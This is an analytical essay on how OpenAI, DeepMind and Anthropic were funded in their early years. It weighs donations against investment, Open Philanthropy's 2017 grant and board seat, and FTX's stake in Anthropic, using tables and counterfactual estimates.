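Between 2016 and 2018, donations to OpenAI rose less than fourfold while its computing bill rose 13-fold. The founders expected the gap to widen. In July 2017 Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion in hardware could be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2018 the board was considering how to attract $10 billion, according to OpenAI's counterclaims. That was 200 times the most OpenAI received from donors in any year.

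Musk also wrote in an email on 26 December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The email is useful evidence because Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning the charitable model, so he had no interest in supporting its claim that donations could not have worked.

In the same counterclaims, OpenAI stated that GPT-3 required over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. At constant prices, every $1,000 spent on training GPT-1 would correspond to $17 million for GPT-3. Computing was getting cheaper, so the real increase in cost was smaller. OpenAI also chose the comparison with hindsight, and nobody could have known the exact multiple in 2018. The comparison does show that the founders were right that costs would rise, though their $10 billion figure turned out to be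 too low.

Rich people were also more willing to invest than to give. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that, in fundraising conversations, the same people had shown an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments." An investor who expects a return can justify putting in much more than a donor can, including other people's money.

A company could also offer staff a share of future profits. Brockman wrote in the same email that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. He hoped to have 900 staff by the end of 2020, and paying them in cash alone would have been very expensive.

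Altman overstated the argument in October 2019, when he said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports that the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion every year. But United Way has a huge number of donors and a long history of collecting from them. OpenAI depended on a few wealthy people, and even with their help it had missed a target of $100 million. A handful of billionaires could in principle have given $10 billion, but none is known to have offered.

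### The capped-profit company and its first investors

OpenAI registered the new company, OpenAI L.P., in Delaware on 19 September 2018 and announced it in March 2019. The charity's board controlled it. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a limit, and anything above that went to the charity. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff over the coming years.

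In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) named two of the investors, Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). Khosla said this was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his own investors a letter of apology, acknowledging how "foolhardy" the deal looked. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment, so his firm could have received at most $5 billion.

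Hoffman's foundation shows why gifts and investments need separate totals. It was among OpenAI's major donors in 2018, and a few months later OpenAI thanked it as an investor. Hoffman may have had the same motives both times, but only the investment bought a claim on future profits. OpenAI also offered Musk a stake, which he declined.

Microsoft, which was not in this first round, agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion, about ten times everything donors had given by the end of 2018. Vanian reported that Altman said the investment was cash, not credit for Microsoft's cloud services. But OpenAI also agreed to run its projects exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, so much of the cash was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing, the cost that had grown fastest under the charity.

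OpenAI's charity held $19.2 million in cash at the start of 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI had wanted more money "even with a $1 billion endowment", but it had no such endowment. The $1 billion was the amount pledged at its launch.

Donors kept giving in 2019, but the charity spent little that year. It had $19.9 million in net assets at the end of 2021, so about 15% of the $133.2 million it had received remained unspent. Those assets may not all have been cash, and some could have been invested in the company. Either way, the gifts that kept the lab running came mostly before 2019 and totalled closer to $97 million than $133 million.

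### Gifts as a share of all the money raised

Gifts made up 99.9% of the charity's revenue from 2016 to 2018. Their share of all the money OpenAI had raised by then is less certain, because the company already existed and Khosla has not said when his firm paid. If his firm's $50 million arrived by the end of 2018, gifts made up 66% of the total.

| Point in time | Gifts so far | Investment so far | Gifts as a share of both |
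|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | $96.9 million | Between nothing and about $50 million | 66% to almost 100% |
| End of 2019, after Microsoft's deal | $130.5 million | At least $1.05 billion | About 11% |
| 2026 | $138.2 million (to 2024) | More than $13 billion | 1% at most |

The 2019 figure includes all of Microsoft's $1 billion, though Microsoft may have paid it over a longer period. It leaves out Hoffman's investment and any others whose size OpenAI didn't announce. Counting those would lower the share a little.

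The 2026 figure is an upper limit because it is based only on Microsoft's investment, which Lazarus puts at more than $13 billion, and OpenAI has raised a great deal from others. If OpenAI's total were similar to the $141 billion that Anthropic has raised, gifts would be about 0.1% of it. OpenAI's valuation, which Fortune (2026) gave as $852 billion in June, is the wrong number to divide by because it is an estimate of the company's worth, not the amount people have put in.

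## The Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant of March 2017 is the best-documented gift that OpenAI received. The foundation published its reasons at the time, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, later said he believed OpenAI would have survived without the money and probably turned to investors sooner. OpenAI's accounts suggest it needed the money more than he implied, but they don't show that it would have closed without the grant.

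### Terms and reasons

The grant was for $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Karnofsky and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected Karnofsky to visit OpenAI about once a week. He planned to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), detailed study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

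OpenAI originally approached the foundation about narrower funding for safety research, and the foundation responded by proposing this grant. It is unclear from the write-up which side first suggested the board seat.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with one of the few labs that were openly trying to build "transformative" AI, roughly meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit that description best. Vicarious, an AI startup, was a possible third, but it published too little for the foundation to be confident. A close partnership could encourage safety research at the lab and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. The foundation also hoped to get to know leading researchers and learn more about the field.

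Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also considered plans for more than ten years ahead very unreliable, so it preferred being in a position to respond to many possible futures over paying for a particular line of research.

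The grant's main purpose was to gain influence, not to speed up AI, as people who defend it today often point out. But the foundation also wrote that it expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", so in 2017 it evidently didn't regard extra research at OpenAI as a drawback it had to accept to get the board seat.

When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible, and Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous if some discoveries needed to stay secret. By 2017 OpenAI had written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement between them.

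### Personal ties and planned reviews

Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these relationships in its write-up.

These ties matter because the foundation based its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers. It didn't say which ones, but at least two of its technical advisers worked for OpenAI. The foundation also consulted other AI labs and safety groups. It saw some advantage in the ties, listing existing informal relationships among the reasons to expect good communication.

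Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz started with his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested in Vicarious in August 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *Good Ventures*. This business connection went unmentioned, though it probably made no difference to the OpenAI grant. If anything, it gave the funders a reason to prefer a competitor of OpenAI. They had therefore already paid for AI research as investors when they chose to support OpenAI with a gift.

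Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It wanted to know whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what the foundation thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. OpenAI clearly remained a leading lab. The answers to the other questions would be much more useful, but the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is not known to have published a review. OpenAI's charity reported only $2.7 million in contributions from all donors in 2020, which suggests that the foundation did not renew the grant at the same level.

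### Three per cent or 23 per cent

The grant looks small beside the money OpenAI had announced and large beside the money it received.

| Compared with | Amount | The grant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Funding commitment announced in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
| All gifts received, 2016 to 2021 | $133.2 million | 23% |
| All gifts received, 2017 to 2019 | $116.7 million | 26% |

The lower two rows assume that Open Philanthropy paid the grant in full. If it did, it gave about four-fifths as much as Musk, who gave slightly less than $30 million before he left the board.

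Open Philanthropy wrote that it usually avoided providing too high a proportion of any organisation's funding. An organisation that depends on one donor answers mainly to that donor, and the donor may be blamed for what the organisation does. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. But OpenAI had received only $13.8 million in gifts the year before, so $10 million a year was a very large addition. Open Philanthropy must have expected other donors to give much more in future, and they did so in 2017.

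The payments may also have come faster than planned. In 2018, OpenAI collected a $20 million pledge a year late, and that is exactly the amount that would have remained of this grant after a first payment of $10 million. The tax return doesn't name the donor and the match could be a coincidence, but few other donors could have pledged that much. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, it supplied 40% of the gifts that OpenAI reported in 2018.

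### What the main funder thinks would have happened

Moskovitz himself estimated the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He did so on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Copies of the discussion now show the comments as anonymous, but Moskovitz's profile page on the forum lists the same comments under his name.

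He was well placed to know, but he had a clear interest in the answer because he was the foundation's main funder and an investor in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. The foundation was also less separate from its funders and founders in early 2017 than it later became. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, says Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, three months after the grant.

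Moskovitz was "quite skeptical" that the grant had sped up AI, because he expected that either an earlier for-profit company or larger gifts from the original donors would otherwise have provided the money. He hoped the foundation's involvement had slowed AI down.

Another participant asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had an equally good way of getting the money. Moskovitz answered that young organisations normally offer seats to their largest backers and don't see this as a sacrifice. He described Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join, with "no worries if not".

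Altman's relaxed manner is weak evidence that OpenAI could do without the money. OpenAI had started 2017 with less than a month's cash, and a founder in that position has a good reason to seem relaxed, because donors don't like feeling that they are rescuing someone.

OpenAI's accounts show that it ended 2017 with $6.8 million in cash. If Open Philanthropy paid the first $10 million of its grant that year, OpenAI would have ended the year $3.2 million short without that money. At its average rate of spending, it would have run out of cash around November, unless it had borrowed more, spent less or found another donor.

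November 2017 would have been a bad time for OpenAI to run out of money because it had recently broken with Musk. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk's liaison to the lab, Shivon Zilis, told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted two more board seats as part of a commitment to keep OpenAI a non-profit. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to make his demands look excessive. But if the account is roughly right, OpenAI would have had only a few weeks of cash left while negotiating control of the lab with the donor best able to help.

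This complicates Moskovitz's prediction of an earlier for-profit company. He seems to have imagined OpenAI creating roughly the company it created in 2019, but a year or two sooner. Without the grant, the founders might instead have had to accept a company on Musk's terms in autumn 2017. The grant could therefore have determined OpenAI's legal form and aims, even if OpenAI would have existed without it. This is a guess about a negotiation that never took place, and the founders might have refused Musk anyway.

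There is good evidence for Moskovitz's other possibility, larger gifts from existing donors, since Reid Hoffman stepped in when Musk withheld his payments. But without the grant, Hoffman and others would have had to replace Musk's money and Open Philanthropy's at the same time. They could probably have kept a smaller OpenAI open, though it is much less clear that they could have paid for the 80% increase in spending in 2018.

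### Money as a number of attempts

The commenter who asked whether OpenAI would still have won Microsoft's investment worried less that the lab would close than that it could not afford enough attempts. Nobody in 2017 could predict which experiments would succeed. If an expensive one gave disappointing results, the researchers would have to either abandon the approach or adjust it and try again, and their choice might depend on how much money was left.

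The commenter illustrated this with an urn full of balls. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive AI model. The chance of missing on all n draws is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A $30 million grant buys 30 more draws. How much they help depends on how many draws the lab could already afford.

| Other money available | Chance of a win without the grant | Chance with 30 more draws | Gain |
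|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 percentage points |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 percentage points |

Thirty draws have a 26% chance of producing at least one win, but they make a difference only if all the other draws fail. With 100 other draws, that happens 37% of the time, so the thirty make a difference about 9.5% of the time (26% of 37%). With 1,000 other draws, it almost never happens, so the extra 30 hardly matter.

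The $100 million row is closest to OpenAI's situation, because the lab's other donors gave about $103 million in total. The bottom row, where the grant looks irrelevant, would apply only if donors had given the full $1 billion that was announced. Microsoft eventually brought OpenAI to that scale, but only after it had produced results worth investing in.

The gain must be multiplied by the chance that nobody would have replaced the money. If that chance was 50%, the grant raised the probability of a win by about 4.8 percentage points, and if it was 10%, by about one point. Moskovitz thought OpenAI would have found a roughly equivalent sum elsewhere, in which case the grant's effect was close to zero. If only half the money had been replaced, OpenAI would have had 115 draws and a 68.5% chance of a win, 4.4 points lower than with the full grant.

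The commenter's 1% figure was only an illustration, but it is close to the odds most favourable to the claim that the grant mattered. If each draw had a 5% chance of success, 100 draws would almost certainly be enough, and the grant would raise the lab's chance of success by only half a percentage point. At 0.1%, the lab would probably fail with or without the grant, and the grant would add 2.7 points. Whatever the odds, 30 extra draws would add at most about 9.6 points for a lab that already has 100.

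Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He had served on the board of Vicarious, which he described as a pure research lab for most of its life, and had watched it raise money many times. Its fundraising depended on investors getting excited about the story and on smaller signs of progress. When Vicarious later turned to robotics and earned a little revenue, investors valued it less. He also thought a team with OpenAI's professional backgrounds could raise money as easily as other technology startups.

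Vicarious is good evidence that a research lab can survive without a spectacular result. It is much weaker evidence that money doesn't affect whether a lab produces one, since Vicarious kept raising money and never became a frontier lab. The example doesn't settle the disagreement, because the urn model is mainly about rank, while Moskovitz was mostly defending a claim about survival.

He also objected that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the "up to $1B" its first donors had promised. This is hard to believe given Musk's withdrawal and the disappointing 2018 fundraising campaign.

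The model also treats every draw as independent, a weakness that neither of them discussed. Researchers learn from failed experiments, and a lab that can't afford an experiment this year may run it next year. Losing $30 million might therefore have delayed a success without preventing it. The grant equaled about seven months of OpenAI's spending at its 2018 rate, which is a reasonable guess at the delay if nobody had replaced any of the money, and a high one if investors would have arrived early.

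### Did OpenAI want the money or the endorsement?

The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's main contribution to OpenAI was its reputation rather than its money. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. Hoffman reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the public support of a foundation known for taking AI risk seriously.

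A companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, also objected that Karnofsky would now spend a fair amount of his time on OpenAI instead of other safety work. It noted that the grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to four AI safety groups combined. The post's main complaint was about OpenAI itself. It argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to check its work carefully, but a close competitor would give both labs a reason to rush.

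Readers raised several objections to the article on the board seat. One asked why OpenAI would need anyone's endorsement when it had famous founders and was hiring all the people it wanted. Another said they had never heard anyone cite the foundation's support as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Ben Hoffman replied that the danger would come in a year or so, when newcomers deciding where to give or work would see OpenAI on the foundation's list of safety grants and take that as a recommendation.

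The argument that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money fails because it depends on the grant being a token amount. The most damaging objection was that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million could be a significant share of the money it could spend. OpenAI's tax filings later confirmed this.

Ben Hoffman anticipated that case. He argued that if the grant made OpenAI substantially larger, the foundation was helping to expand an organisation that made AI more dangerous. This position is consistent, but it is a different criticism, because it depends on whether OpenAI was harmful overall and whether someone else would have provided the money. The low price of the board seat has no bearing on either question.

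OpenAI could still have wanted the money and benefited from the endorsement. One defender of the grant on the EA Forum thought its main drawback was encouraging people from the movement to take jobs at OpenAI. They guessed that such staff had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, far more than $30 million could have done, though most of them would have worked there without the grant. The guess has no calculation behind it, but it suggests that the endorsement could matter more than the money, even if it influenced only a few talented people.

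After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a contributor to *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread* complained that the effective altruism movement had backed him with "EA money and credibility" in exchange for a board seat, without good enough reason to trust him.

### What the board seat achieved

Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky did on the board. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally share, and noted that it is hard to prove what any one director changed. Another forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. A second-hand account without details is weak evidence, though confidentiality would hide real successes as well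 as failures.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, when Patel asked whether some of his giving might have done harm. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been harmful, and said the grant had to be judged separately because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions.

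His comparison with a replacement company is reasonable, but it is a better argument for OpenAI than for the grant. If OpenAI would have existed anyway, as Moskovitz believed, the grant's benefits include only the changes that Karnofsky or the money brought about, not OpenAI's advantage over its likely replacement. Karnofsky gave no examples of such changes in his answer.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some suspect that Karnofsky recommended her, but Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant mentions no right to choose a successor. Toner was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. He returned within days, and she lost her seat.

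That episode showed that a majority on the board could not keep its most important decision in place once staff and investors opposed it. Critics treat it as proof that the grant bought no lasting influence, but it is a poor test of the 2017 decision to make the grant. Open Philanthropy had bought one person a voice in the early years, when OpenAI had no large investors who could overrule its directors.

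Supporters have credited the grant with later successes on equally thin evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment over four years, and one forum user thought that this alone had justified the $30 million. Another replied that computing power for training AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. Karnofsky had also left two years before the promise, so any credit would depend on the influence of people or habits he left behind.

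Christiano, who was named in the 2017 disclosures, has since joined OpenAI's board. In September 2026 he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he would serve on its safety and security committee. Nothing connects his appointment to the grant. He took care to avoid the problem Ben Hoffman had described nine years earlier, stating that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also urged people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which nobody outside OpenAI can yet do for Karnofsky's four years on the board.

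## Investments by philanthropists in DeepMind and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy received no shares for its grant to OpenAI, but several donors with similar worries about AI bought shares in other labs. They supplied part of DeepMind's early funding and most or all of the first $704 million that Anthropic raised. About $500 million of that came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was misusing its customers' deposits. Anthropic could probably have raised its first round elsewhere, but it would have struggled to replace FTX's money before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

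### DeepMind's first investors

Jaan Tallinn made a fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. In March that year he talked for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and became convinced that advanced AI was a threat. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he then invested in AI companies hoping to steer them towards safety. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board.

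Elon Musk also bought DeepMind shares, as did Peter Thiel's venture capital firm Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. The British company register shows that Founders Fund's final stake was about 27%, but it is less clear how much Tallinn and Musk invested.

Founders Fund's investment in DeepMind is a doubtful case of philanthropy. Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and was later one of OpenAI's named donors, but a venture capital fund mostly invests other people's money and owes them a return. The fund's shares were therefore ordinary venture capital, unlike Tallinn's and Musk's, which count as philanthropists' investments. Thiel's personal interest in AI may well have led the fund to invest in DeepMind, however.

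Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at between about $400 million and $650 million. If every share sold for the same price, Founders Fund received between $110 million and $180 million.

DeepMind first sold shares in 2011, so it relied on outside investors for only about three years before Google bought it. Google could fund it on a larger scale, and by 2017 the lab's annual expenses were as large as some estimates of the purchase price. The sale also ended the early investors' ownership, and with it any influence Tallinn had as a shareholder.

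### Anthropic's first two rounds

Tallinn knew Dario Amodei before Anthropic existed. He had offered to support safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei regularly while Amodei worked there. Semafor reported that Tallinn put no money into OpenAI, but OpenAI thanked him as a donor in 2018. He may have made a pledge that he never paid, or Semafor may have meant only that he didn't invest.

Accounts also differ on who contacted whom first in 2021. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. According to the Russian-language Forbes.kz article *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026), Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn among others. Both accounts could be true if the two already knew each other.

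Anthropic announced the first round in May 2021, and Anthropic announced a second, much larger one in 2022.

| | First round (Series A), 2021 | Second round (Series B), 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
| Led by | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Other named investors | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
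| Unnamed investors | "Others" | None mentioned |

Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Bankman-Fried ran FTX, Singh was one of its senior engineers, and Ellison ran its sister company, the trading firm Alameda Research.

Neither announcement gives the amount each investor paid. A lead investor negotiates a round's terms but may supply only a small part of the money. Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups by 2023, according to Semafor. He can't have supplied most of Anthropic's first round unless his total across all those startups was far above $100 million.

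The second round was much more lopsided. FTX's side put in about $500 million, or 86%, which left roughly $80 million for everyone else.

The two rounds together came to $704 million, more than five times what OpenAI received in gifts from 2016 to 2021. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that Amodei quickly raised $1.1 billion from billionaires. That figure probably includes about $300 million that Google invested soon after the second round, which would bring the total to just over $1 billion. Google's money was an ordinary corporate investment, so $704 million is the better starting point for estimating how much philanthropists invested.

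Anthropic planned to spend most of its money on computing. In 2021 Amodei said the company expected to focus on research at first. When it announced its second funding round, it had about 40 staff and had just raised $14.5 million per employee. It said the money would help build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying how to make large AI models safer.

### Why FTX's money was not philanthropy

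Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism and said he had set out to get rich to give the money away. Lists of the movement's contributions to AI labs therefore often include FTX's $500 million alongside Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

FTX's money was legally an investment because it bought shares in Anthropic. Even if Bankman-Fried had intended to give away all the profit, the donations would have come later and gone to recipients other than Anthropic.

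FTX also had no right to spend much of its money. In 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, after prosecutors showed that FTX had let Alameda take billions of dollars of customers' deposits and use them for investments, donations and other purposes. A person can't validly give away someone else's property, so FTX's money would have been a poor example of philanthropy even if Anthropic had been a charity.

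After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its new managers had to raise money to repay its creditors, most of them customers. They sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

Anthropic kept the $500 million it had raised in 2022 but received none of the $1.3 billion, because one investor was selling existing shares to another. Creditors had little reason to pursue Anthropic for the $500 million because they could sell the shares, whereas Alameda's earlier gift to OpenAI had left them with nothing to sell.

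The creditors would have made far more by waiting. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Even if later share sales had reduced FTX's stake to 1%, it would have been worth $15 billion. But the managers of a bankrupt company have a duty to repay its creditors, and few of them would have accepted waiting two more years in the hope of a higher price.

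### Charities that own shares in labs

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Polaris Ventures, was a non-profit that funded work on risks from new technologies. Anthropic named the centre itself as an investor in both rounds, which suggests that it bought the shares with its own assets. FTX's investment left about $80 million of the second round for all the other investors. The centre probably put in much less than that, because at least four others shared the remainder.

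The centre bought shares with money its donors had given it, so any total of support for Anthropic should count that money once, as investment.

Tallinn can keep the profits from his investment, but a charity that buys a stake in a lab must spend its profits on its charitable purposes, so a successful purchase should eventually pay for more grants. Owning a stake also creates a conflict of interest for a funder of AI safety work, because the funder becomes richer as the lab grows and may have to decide whether to support the lab's critics.

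Moskovitz later made a similar arrangement. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally from their sale, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The shares would have been worth billions of dollars by November 2026. The couple's spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

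The 2025 transfer was a large gift to the non-profit, but it gave Anthropic no new money and doesn't turn the couple's 2021 investment into a gift to the company. The transfer addresses the suspicion that they backed Anthropic to get richer. But without the non-profit's name, outsiders can't tell whether it has sold the shares, what it will fund, or how much control the couple have over it.

At least three other charitable or public-benefit bodies own, have owned or expect to own part of a frontier lab.

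| Body | Lab | How it gets its stake | New money for the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | Bought shares in 2021 and 2022 | Yes |
| Reid Hoffman's foundation | OpenAI | Invested in the capped-profit company by 2019 | Yes |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's unnamed non-profit | Anthropic | Received the couple's shares in 2025 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | Kept 26% when the company changed its legal form in 2025 | No |
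| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Anthropic plans to dedicate 5% of its shares | No |

Only the first two gave a lab money in exchange for their stakes. In the other cases, charity benefits, or is meant to benefit, from a lab's success. Pollard reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the public sale price. That is more than 800 times what OpenAI received in gifts up to 2021, but it is only a pledge so far, and its value will change with the share price.

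### Their share of Anthropic's funding

All the money Anthropic had raised by mid-2022 came from its first two rounds. Their share of its total funding fell quickly once large technology companies began to invest.

| Point in time | Total raised | First two rounds | First two rounds without FTX's $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 2022 round | $704 million | 100% | 29% |
| After Google's first investment | About $1.0 billion | 70% | 20% |
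| After Amazon's first payment, September 2023 | About $2.7 billion | 26% | 8% |
| August 2025 | $14.3 billion | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| October 2026 | $141 billion | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| After the public share sale, November 2026 | About $258 billion | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The Amazon row includes a $450 million round from May 2023 and Amazon's first $1.25 billion. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, according to the investment company Allocations. The 2025 total comes from *OpenAI’s latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025). Mowshowitz took the October 2026 total from Anthropic's filing for its share sale.

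For the last row, Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public sale and a simultaneous private sale. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gives a lower total of $107.3 billion. The difference is probably extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed for up to 123.75 million of these shares, worth about $10 billion at the final price of $83 each. Using NPR's total would hardly change the percentages.

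The percentages may be slightly too high for philanthropists' money alone, because the first round included unnamed investors and the last column still includes whatever Ellison and Singh paid personally. They would be too low if Tallinn or others bought more shares in later rounds.

The early investors' share of the money Anthropic has raised understates how much of the company they came to own. Moskovitz must have put less than $124 million into Anthropic's first funding round, which is under 0.05% of all the money the company has raised. A stake worth even $2 billion at the public sale would be 0.13% of the company. Early shares were cheap because Anthropic might easily have failed.

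By November 2026, a single supplier could invest far more than all the early investors combined. Zinner reported that Google paid about $10 billion for shares at the time of the public sale, roughly 14 times the total raised in the first two rounds.

### Could ordinary investors have replaced the money?

Anthropic's founders had an unusually strong record in 2021. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which describe how predictably language models improve with more computing power and data. They had also worked on training AI from human preferences, which later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. But Anthropic had no product or revenue, and it wanted to raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

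Venture capitalists were not convinced by Anthropic, according to Forbes. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, recalled that "AI was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing". Most traditional firms still stayed away in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous, because they feared spending billions on a company that seemed unlikely to beat its rivals. Spark Capital was the exception. Yasmin Razavi wrote two long memos to persuade her partners there, and the firm led a $450 million round that May at a valuation of $5 billion.

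This is good evidence that the money was hard to replace, but Forbes was profiling the one investor who had said yes, and founders of successful companies tend to remember the people who doubted them. Amodei also found billionaire investors quickly, so he may never have needed to offer venture capitalists terms attractive enough to persuade them. Their absence in 2021 therefore doesn't prove that they would have refused.

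Other investors could probably have supplied at least most of Anthropic's $124 million round. Khosla Ventures had put $50 million into OpenAI before GPT-3 existed, even though its returns on the investment were capped. Anthropic would have needed two or three investors willing to take a similar risk, and it could have offered them uncapped returns and a team with a better record than OpenAI's team had in 2018. Some other AI labs raised money from ordinary investors in these years. If Anthropic had raised only half the amount, it could have started with fewer staff and smaller experiments.

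It seems very unlikely that venture capitalists would have matched FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic on any terms the founders would have accepted. Spark's $75 million cheque was the largest in the firm's history, and it came after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted such products. Anthropic would have needed almost seven cheques of that size to replace FTX's money a year earlier, when the case for investing was much weaker.

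A large technology company could have funded Anthropic if FTX had not. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic within about a year of FTX's investment. If Google had been willing to invest the same amount without FTX's money, Anthropic would have lacked $500 million for less than a year, and then about $200 million for somewhat longer. But Google might have been less interested in Anthropic if the lab had done less research by then.

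FTX's money therefore probably sped Anthropic up, by as much as a year. The effect could have been much smaller, because money doesn't speed up research until the lab spends it, and how much Anthropic had spent by the time Google invested is unclear. Forbes wrote that the $1.1 billion was enough for an early version of Claude but not enough to train it fully to compete with ChatGPT. Without FTX's money, which was nearly half of that total, Anthropic would have been further behind OpenAI, and investors who already feared backing an also-ran would have had more reason to stay away. FTX's money therefore plausibly affected Anthropic's rank among AI labs too.

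Anthropic would probably have existed without FTX, since it had raised $124 million before FTX invested.

### What the investors got besides shares

The philanthropists did not ask for much formal control. Tallinn led the first round without taking a board seat. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted his concerns to be well represented. Muehlhauser served on the board. Moskovitz was a board observer, so he could attend meetings but not vote. Amodei has said that he kept Bankman-Fried off the board and gave him only non-voting shares.

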